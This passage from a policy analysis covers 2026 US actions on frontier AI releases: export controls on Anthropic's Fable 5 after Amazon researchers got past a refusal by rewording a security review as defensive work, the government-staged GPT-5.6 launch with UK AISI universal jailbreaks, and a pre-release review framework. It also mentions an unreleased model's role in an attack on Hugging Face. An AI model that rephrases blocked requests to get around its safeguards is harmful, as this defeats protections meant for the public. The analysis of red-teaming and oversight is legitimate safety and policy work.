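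Anthropic already blocked users in adversary countries, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address or a bank card can suggest where someone is, but not their nationality. Many requests also reach a model through another company's software. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that customers may have built the models into coding tools, sales platforms or automated agents that their foreign staff use. Checking who logs in to Claude would miss those people. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, so Anthropic would have taken a large legal risk by leaving the models running for anyone it could not identify.

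Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The company might then be able to comply with a similar order in future without cutting off Americans.

### Is using a model an export?

When someone in Toronto uses Fable 5, the weights stay on servers Anthropic controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and a Fable user sees neither the weights nor the code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

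In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the House thought this necessary because the controls had not traditionally covered software used over the internet.

The government could reply that using a model does reveal the technology, because a foreign company could copy it through distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code that it can run. With a lot of work, an engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code. The export rules still exclude object code from deemed exports,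 so the possibility of laborious copying has not been enough in the past.

Another theory treats the model's answers as the export. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool might count as technology. Rozenshtein thinks this is arguable. But Lutnick's order covered the models as a whole, and almost everything people ask them is harmless. Under this theory, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest to justify a blanket ban, and that was in dispute.

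The case for control is much stronger for the weights, because an Anthropic employee with direct access to them handles the technology itself. But Rozenshtein warns that barring the company's foreign researchers could have kept out some of the people it needed to fix the problem.

Lutnick's choice of legal powers raised further problems. The military-intelligence regulation covers users from specified countries, yet the order also applied to Canadians and Britons. The 2018 Act requires an interagency process and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed that process and whether it had tested other developers' models against the same standard.

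Lawyers disagreed about how serious these problems were. Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts had previously treated published computer code as protected speech. In the case of ordinary users, who receive only the models' answers, the objections look stronger than the government's likely replies.

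Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes software for litigators, is based in the United States, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It sued the federal government on 23 June and called the harm from losing Fable 5 "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion argued the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. Legion's lawyers said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Anthropic had chosen to negotiate instead of suing, so neither company obtained a ruling on whether access to a model is an export.

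### What the bypass could do

Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", as quoted by Rozenshtein. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called it a narrow jailbreak used to find a small number of minor flaws, all already known.

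On the day of the order, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, though the company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Anthropic therefore knew something about the bypass, but objected that the government had not explained its concern in writing.

Anthropic also showed Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws. Her account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* is the most detailed from an outsider. Amazon's researchers had tested Fable on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused a direct request for a security review but complied when the researchers reworded it as routine defensive work. They then turned its output into test scripts through several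 manual steps. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), Moussouris said that the paper discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code, and she thought the government had misread it.

This was a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, since rewording the request got Fable to do something its safeguards had just blocked. Moussouris argued that it was not a bypass, because defenders need a model that can find flaws, repair them and test the repairs. Her better point is that the result was useful mainly to defenders. Attackers could use the same output to find flaws in unrepaired code, but they could already get that help elsewhere.

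Anthropic's tests support her on this. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, though Anthropic's statement on 12 June did not mention this code. When the company gave that task to eight other models, all of them could produce the same demonstration, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models.

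Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result. It gave no success rates or numbers of attempts, which matter if a weaker model needs many more tries. But a false claim would be easy to refute, because Amazon and the government had the same report and could run the same models. Anthropic also said it had reviewed the evidence with both.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, arguing that several other models could review code for flaws in the same way. Moussouris, who signed the letter, noted that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's paper. The letter is good evidence of what security experts thought of the available models but much weaker evidence of what Amazon had found.

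The comparison tests show that the results in Amazon's paper gave an attacker almost no uplift, but they cannot show the most that an attacker could have achieved with the bypass. If Haiku 4.5 can complete a task, Fable's success at it does not show whether the bypass gives access to the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. To find out, testers would need to use Amazon's method to try Fable on a task that Mythos 5 can complete and Opus 4.8 cannot, such as an attack on a well-defended browser. If Fable succeeded, the officials would be right about the bypass, however simple Amazon's examples were. Neither side described such a test in its public statements.

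Anthropic had some related evidence from before the launch. An automated attacker had tried to get models to complete short hacking tasks, restarting whenever the safeguards blocked it. Most of the tasks were simple, and some were no harder than encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic reported that it had seen no successful jailbreaks of the released system on more complex and realistic tasks. This supports its account, though the automated attacker may not have tried Amazon's approach.

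### The return of Mythos 5, then Fable 5

Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it without a licence to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies could now use Mythos 5.

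The government had thus approved Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while the more restricted Fable 5 stayed offline. This makes sense if officials were relying on different protections for each model. They knew who would use Mythos 5 and could remove an organisation from the list at any time. Fable 5 was for the general public, so its safety depended much more on the classifiers.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report, and the controls on both models ended on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic, and in the rest the model might give information too vague to help an attacker.

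A 99% block rate offers less protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a user would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and anyone monitoring the account can see repeated failures. Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

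Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* observed that the new filter leaves Fable's abilities intact and does nothing about undiscovered techniques. The filter may not even keep a user from learning about the flaws in Amazon's report, because a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can identify the same flaws. The filter would prevent much more harm if Amazon's technique also worked for attacks that only a Mythos-class model can carry out.

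The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had already accepted many such errors when it designed Fable. It set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would reach only this "safety margin" and not the dangerous abilities beyond it. Anthropic classed Amazon's bypass as one that reached only the margin. That is reasonable for finding simple flaws, but less clearly so for the exploit demonstration, because the classifiers were supposed to block exploitation.

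Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. Anthropic blocked the reported technique, but the extra false alarms suggest she was right that defenders would end up with a weaker model.

Anthropic reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, had examined both the old and the new safeguards. It wrote that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had the most to gain from a favorable verdict, and its account did not include CAISI's methods or results. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* quotes a more reserved public statement from Lutnick, who wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. He would probably not have lifted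 the controls if his own testers had objected, so their approval of the new safeguards is easy to believe.

CAISI reportedly considered the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, which is more awkward for the government. If they were, Lutnick withdrew a model over one narrow failure in a system that his own department's experts rated highly. Anthropic's comparison tests suggest that this gap was minor, although strong safeguards can still have serious gaps.

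### A scale for judging jailbreaks

Part of the trouble was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic proposed a scale with four criteria, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Two criteria concern what an attacker gains, and the others concern how quickly the jailbreak could cause real harm. Applied to Amazon's bypass, the scale gives roughly these results:

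| Criterion | A jailbreak scores high if | Amazon's bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | it takes the user far beyond existing tools | Low: eight other models could write the same exploit demonstration |
| Breadth | one technique works for many kinds of attack | Probably low: it found several flaws but produced only one exploit demonstration |
| Ease of weaponization | it takes little effort to turn into an attack | Medium: the request was simple, but the test scripts took several manual steps |
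| Discoverability | the technique is easy to obtain | Medium at first, high once news reports had described it |

After Fable returned, Anthropic published an early draft of the scale. A jailbreak counts as severe only if it goes beyond what is already widely available, or substantially reduces the skill, time or resources an attacker needs, according to SecurityBrief UK. Amazon's bypass was minor by that standard. The rule avoids a problem with adding up the scores for each criterion, which could make a jailbreak look serious because it was easy to find and use, even if it gave an attacker nothing new.

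The draft illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have been extremely valuable to attackers. Finding it now would count as no gain, because ordinary scanners can find it too. The US government reasoned similarly in 1999, when it raised its export limits on computers that had become too widely available to control.

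This also exposes a weakness in the low score for Amazon's bypass. Some of Amazon's examples were publicly known flaws, and the draft scale never counts finding those as much of a gain. The planted flaws were new, but apparently simple enough for other models to find. A serious jailbreak tested only on easy examples would receive the same low score. The scale would be more useful if it required testers to try a new jailbreak on harder targets before scoring it.

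An agreed scale would probably not have settled the June dispute by itself. Officials who believed the bypass gave access to all of Mythos's cyber abilities would have scored it high for capability gain and breadth, while Anthropic would have scored it low. The two sides would also have needed to agree on who should run the tests. CAISI was an obvious candidate, and the pre-release testing that Anthropic later promised the government would make it easier for CAISI to run them quickly.

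### Distrust before and after the order

Anthropic's relations with the administration were already poor, partly because of its court fight with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The way it expanded access to Mythos had also damaged trust, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan describe. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the officials suspected of links to China. Other news reports named the company as SK Telecom, which denied any links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off one global telecommunications company when the government asked.

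The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. If so, part of the government wanted controls before anyone at Amazon had found a bypass. This would help explain why the order included Mythos 5. Approved users of Mythos 5 already had it without the cyber safeguards, so they had no need to bypass Fable 5's.

Officials also cited the model's capability. One told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. The order is therefore some evidence that the model was highly capable, but it adds little to UK AISI's spring results for Mythos Preview, since Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to that model or somewhat stronger. Capability also does not explain the timing, because the model was just as capable when Lutnick lifted the controls.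 Before the launch, Anthropic had told the government about it several times without receiving an objection, according to a source close to the company.

Between the launch and the order, officials learned of Amazon's report and saw how Anthropic responded to it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have imposed controls if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access. Fox Business's sources said the company had dismissed the government's concerns and claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said that the company's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

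These accounts can be reconciled if Anthropic was willing to repair the bypass but unwilling to take Fable down while it did so. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily. For Anthropic, 90 minutes was very little time to assess a threat that nobody had described. But officials saw a company that had spent two months warning about the dangers of Mythos and now seemed unworried by a flaw in its safeguards.

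Anthropic's choice of reviewer may have made things worse. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, relays an Axios report that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". Her politics don't affect whether Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit. If officials discounted her reading because of them, they lost the only detailed outside assessment of Amazon's paper and the advice of an expert who sits on one of the Commerce Department's technical advisory committees.

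When the controls ended, Anthropic made several commitments meant to prevent another such dispute:

- It will give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
- It will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
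- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for testing and security.

The early testing partly extends existing practice, since Anthropic had already worked with the government on pre-release tests for nearly two years. Anthropic had also let officials see Fable 5 before its release, but that did not prevent the order. Letting officials test the safeguards, with Anthropic's engineers available to help, could help more because the June dispute was about a failure of safeguards.

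Anthropic also opened a programme for outside researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the programme's openness. Researchers do not have to sign a confidentiality agreement, may publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and can warn other developers whose models have the same weakness. But the programme pays nothing and does not cover jailbreaks for biological or chemical weapons.

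The government made fewer promises. In the 26 June letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed. He set no criteria for imposing the controls again and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, written by Legion's lawyers, who have an interest in the matter, criticises the terms on which the controls ended. Anthropic had said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, but the settlement that restored its models did not create one.

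## The government-requested limits on GPT-5.6

In late June 2026, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. The offices were the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

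OpenAI agreed. It gave about 20 companies access on 26 June and released the model to the public on 9 July. The two sides have since described the arrangement differently, and a White House official has denied that the government approved anything.

### From the request to the general release

OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. The company knew it might have to stagger the release. It did not expect the government to approve each customer or to limit the number of customers to about 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*.

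Altman told staff about the limited release on Wednesday 24 June. He also spoke that day to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. The Decoder reported that Lutnick warned OpenAI not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies.

The limits covered three models. Sol is the most capable, Terra is cheaper, and Luna is the cheapest and fastest. OpenAI did not name the companies that received the models. Over the next two weeks, CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would make all three models generally available that Thursday.

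### A request or an approval

Altman wrote in a memo on 25 June that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", The Information reported. OpenAI used milder language in its public announcement the next day, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which said that the company was acting at the government's request and starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said it shared names with the government, which gave feedback.

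Approving customers one by one amounts to a veto, whereas sharing a list of names could be a courtesy. When Axios' *Scoop* reported on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". The official cited the 2 June executive order, which rules out mandatory licensing of AI models, and said decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies".

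The order did not bind OpenAI, as the official correctly said, but Lutnick had used a different legal power to force Anthropic's models offline two weeks earlier, and he was now telling OpenAI to wait for more agencies. Altman's memo is probably the better guide to how the arrangement worked, because he was telling his staff which customers they could serve. However, he had some reason to blame the government for a delay that customers would dislike.

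Stronger evidence would come from a case where officials objected to a company and OpenAI had to decide whether to serve it anyway. The published accounts mention no such case, but they do show that OpenAI accepted tighter limits than it had expected and described them to its staff as government approval.

### Was GPT-5.6 "Mythos-like"?

The administration's reason for intervening became public through an anonymous source, who told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. The source did not define the phrase. It could mean that GPT-5.6 scored about as well as Anthropic's Mythos models on cyber tests, or that it could find unknown flaws in well-defended software and turn them into complete attacks with little human help, the ability that had most alarmed people about Mythos Preview.

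The test scores fit the first meaning, at least for Sol. ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, gives a model credit for up to 16 steps per flaw, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced the general release.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Who had access on 26 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
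| Claude Mythos 5 | 78% | more than 100 approved US companies and agencies |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 74.2% | selected organisations |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.5% | about 20 approved companies |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.9% | about 20 approved companies |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.9% | general public, with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | general public, with safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.2% | about 20 approved companies |

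Sol nearly matched Mythos Preview and used about a third as many output tokens. But the benchmark gives partial credit, so two models with similar scores may have completed different numbers of attacks. A model that got through 12 of the 16 steps on every flaw would score 75% without completing any attacks.

Luna scored well below GPT-5.5, which was already available to anyone, so "Mythos-like" cannot have described Luna, whatever the term meant. The officials seem to have treated GPT-5.6 as a single release, so customers who wanted only Luna, the weakest model, had to wait until the government was satisfied about the strongest one.

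ExploitGym gives credit only for a complete attack. In OpenAI's tests, Sol succeeded 24.9% of the time in two hours, about 65% more often than GPT-5.5, which succeeded 15.1% of the time. In the benchmark's original tests, Mythos Preview had led GPT-5.5 by 31%. These results suggest that Sol was at least close to Mythos Preview, but they do not show that it was better, because the test setups differed.

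UK AISI also found Sol stronger than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, in 7 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10. Two equally capable models would differ by that much only around 5% of the time. The newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. UK AISI again cautioned that real networks are harder targets.

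The security company Irregular saw a smaller difference. Its FrontierCyber benchmark asks models to break into current, commercially available software and devices with their normal defences on and no planted flaws. Sol succeeded at 19 of 197 challenges and GPT-5.5 at 11 of 205, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* called Sol slightly stronger than GPT-5.5 and noted that GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws. Each success cost about the same or slightly more with Sol than with GPT-5.5.

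Some of Sol's successes were still impressive. In one test, Irregular asked it to break out of a sandboxed program. Sol looked through the program's public code history and noticed a fix made 55 minutes before the test began. It worked out that the installed version still had the flaw and had a working attack within five hours of the fix. Ordinary users did not get the fix for another four days.

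The evidence for the second meaning of "Mythos-like" was weaker. OpenAI gave Sol several days and a large computing budget to search for flaws in well-defended software, including the Chromium and Firefox browsers. Sol found real flaws and built parts of exploits, but never a complete attack. OpenAI said the main problem was judging which leads deserved more work. Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for every major browser.

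On this basis OpenAI rated Sol "High" for cybersecurity rather than "Critical", its top level. A model is High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI also rated Terra and Luna High, as it had GPT-5.5 and two earlier models, so the rating does not explain why officials restricted this release but not the previous one.

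Later work suggests the June tests may have understated what the model could contribute to an attack. In August, OpenAI said its researchers had used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security requests, to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. An attacker could have combined them to escape the browser's sandbox, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). However, expert researchers directed the model, so this was not the unaided attack that the Critical level describes.

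"Mythos-like" therefore fairly describes Sol's scores on exploit benchmarks and simulated networks, but the public evidence does not show that Sol could attack well-defended software on its own, as Anthropic said Mythos Preview could. Similarity to Mythos alone also does not explain the limits, because GPT-5.5 was already public and, as Willison (2026) noted in April, comparable to Mythos in UK AISI's tests. Sol clearly outperformed GPT-5.5 on the exploit tests, but the government's approach to new models had changed at least as much as the models had.

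### What changed in the 13 days

OpenAI published one system card with the limited release and another with the general release. Both reported the same capability rating and the same results from OpenAI's own tests. The company had also done much of its work on safeguards before the limited release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) already described 700,000 hours of AI chip time spent searching for universal jailbreaks, and a fix that cut the success rate of the most effective one from 10% to zero.

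The July card added results from UK AISI, which found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. The testers had help that a real attacker would lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and immediate feedback from its filters. OpenAI worked to fix each reported jailbreak, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

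Four private testing companies began attacking the safeguards on 3 June, about three weeks before the limited release, and continued for two more weeks during it. OpenAI said that it fixed everything they found before 9 July.

OpenAI also said in July that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It did not say how much of that increase came after 26 June. Both cards report the share of high-risk cyber examples that the monitoring system caught in a deliberately difficult test, which was 81.6% in June and 80.6% in July. The system may have blocked more by treating more kinds of request as forbidden, which would also stop more legitimate work. OpenAI accepted this and let users send a blocked request to a weaker model.

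Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*. He also called the government's technical abilities "impressive". But the system cards do not identify which changes officials requested, and OpenAI had already planned two more weeks of human testing when the limited release began. OpenAI would probably have made some of the repairs without the government's request, though perhaps after the public had the model.

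The general release followed more testing and repairs to the safeguards. Nothing published in those 13 days suggested that Sol was less capable than officials had feared, and UK AISI's network results were evidence against that.

### Whether Anthropic had been singled out

The request to OpenAI weakened the suspicion, reasonable until then, that the June export controls came mainly from the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Officials who only wanted to punish Anthropic would have had little reason to hold back its largest rival. In thezvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, the AI security researcher Jeffrey Ladish calls the request "decent evidence" that the government was not just targeting Anthropic. Axios also concluded that Anthropic was no longer being singled out.

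The request to limit GPT-5.6 is weaker evidence against a mixed motive for restricting Anthropic. Once officials had restricted Anthropic's best model, leaving a similar OpenAI model alone would have looked like favouritism. They could have been harsher on Anthropic in early June because they distrusted it, and then felt obliged to treat OpenAI similarly.

The government also treated the two companies differently. It made a request to OpenAI before launch, after weeks of talks, but issued a legal order to Anthropic after its models were on sale. OpenAI's cooperation may explain some of the difference, since officials did not need to order a company that had agreed. But Anthropic had also briefed the government before its launch.

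The decision on GPT-5.5 is harder for the administration to justify. UK AISI had developed a universal jailbreak for it in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Officials left it on the market in June while withdrawing Fable 5 over a bypass that Anthropic described as narrow. One official responded that other models were less capable than Mythos, and the exploit benchmarks give this some support.

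By July the government was treating the two companies more alike. Both released their models to the public after fixing the jailbreaks that testers had reported, although nobody could rule out others.

### Objections to the arrangement

OpenAI accepted the limits but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". It argued that the limits kept the best tools from developers, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. In July it added that blocking too much also creates a security risk, because attackers can turn to other models while defenders go without. OpenAI said it had agreed to the limits because they were the fastest route to a general release while the administration worked out a repeatable process.

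The administration argued that models this powerful need adequate safeguards before public release, according to Axios' source. Roytburg and Nolan describe the aim as keeping advanced cyber abilities away from criminals and hostile states. UK AISI's jailbreaks are good evidence for this concern. If OpenAI had released Sol to everyone on 26 June, attackers could have looked for the same weaknesses while testers were still reporting them. But the argument supports a short delay better than it supports choosing customers one at a time, since OpenAI could have repaired the safeguards without officials reviewing its customer list.

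Critics objected most to the lack of rules. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the country had an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Without published criteria or a way to appeal, neither a company nor anyone else can tell whether officials are holding back its model because of a test result or a grudge.

Another concern was that the limits slowed the release of models but not their development. The AI commentator Andrew Curran, whom thezvi quotes at length, argued that the gap between internal and public models would therefore "steadily widen". Before GPT-5.6 was released, OpenAI's active researchers were each generating, on average, more than twice as many tokens a day with it as at the peak of GPT-5.5 use.

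But if every model reaches the public two weeks late, the public stays two weeks further behind and the gap doesn't keep growing. It would widen if each review took longer than the last, or if the companies progressed faster, so that the same two weeks covered a larger improvement. Curran also warned that Chinese developers, which he put about nine months behind, would start to catch up. Thezvi accepted that estimate and thought a two-month delay would still leave American companies about seven months ahead. The 13 days that GPT-5.6 spent in limited release used up about a twentieth of that nine-month lead.

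## The White House framework for reviewing models before release

OpenAI had accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 while it waited for the administration to work out a repeatable process. President Trump had ordered the process on 2 June 2026, before either of that month's interventions. Under this voluntary scheme, developers let the government examine their most capable models before release. Officials finished it by the start of August but have not published it, so most of what outsiders know comes from Trump's order and from people who attended the briefings. Several developers also have older testing agreements with CAISI.

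### Testing agreements with CAISI

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before and after public release, and it would suggest safety improvements in return, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. The institute kept testing models after the Trump administration renamed it, though many people had expected it to turn away from safety.

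In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated two older agreements. The agreements cover testing before release, further assessments afterwards and joint research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The department described them as a way to measure what models can do and did not mention any power to delay a release.

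The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public reporting of test results and left out some leading developers. The lack of reporting mattered in June, when the public learned CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards mainly from Anthropic.

Trump's June order gave the main roles to other agencies. It calls for consulting the Commerce Department through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, but does not mention CAISI. Axios reported that a department spokesperson declined to answer questions about this.

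### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Officials had disagreed about how strict the order should be. Politico described three camps, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. David Sacks favoured few restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter limits on models such as Mythos. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles wanted companies to offer the government a first look voluntarily, which is close to what Trump signed. Tom's Hardware reported that an early draft would have made the review mandatory. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that a later draft made it voluntary but allowed 90 days for it, which the final order cut to 30.

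Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up the review. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to set a threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, makes the decision but must consult several other officials, including the National Cyber Director.

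Officials also had to design a framework with three options for developers:

- They can ask the government whether a model they are still developing is covered.
- They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".
- They can work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before the limited release, although news reports often describe them as a review before public release. If the government took all 30 days and trusted partners then had a model for 13 days, as they did with GPT-5.6, the public would get it 43 days after the government did.

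The order defines covered models by their cyber abilities alone. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) described the policy as focused on cybersecurity and national security, with little attention to wider safety concerns.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits only what officials can do under that section, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export-control law to take two models offline. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer who thought officials had turned the scheme into a licensing requirement would have to sue under some other law.

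The Congressional Research Service also found that the scheme will miss dangerous models if a major developer stays out, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It noted that the order provides no new money and that government systems holding details of the most capable models could become targets for attackers.

### The unpublished August framework

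On 3 August, the White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order requires secrecy for the cyber benchmark but not for the framework. A White House official said that just because the framework was unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast" it to everyone.

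The next day, officials went through the document at the White House with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Uninvited companies and US allies did not learn what the document contained, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

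People briefed on the meetings described some of the framework's contents to reporters. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, a covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define the last two terms. They could extend beyond the order's cyber threshold to other national security risks, such as biological dangers, or they could merely restate it.

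Several groups of officials share the review. During it, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the framework restricts internal use, which most rules about release ignore. Internal use matters because an unreleased OpenAI model had been involved in the attack on Hugging Face that summer. But officials also told companies to submit models as close to release as possible, when staff may already have been using them for months.

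The framework excludes open models and says that nothing in it restricts them after release. This makes sense for models that are already public, since nobody can recall the weights, but less sense for new ones. A developer could avoid review of a very capable new model by publishing its weights, which it could not undo. Few developers would give up the revenue from a leading closed model just to avoid a 30-day review, so the gap probably matters most for companies that already publish their weights.

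### What outsiders can infer from a secret threshold

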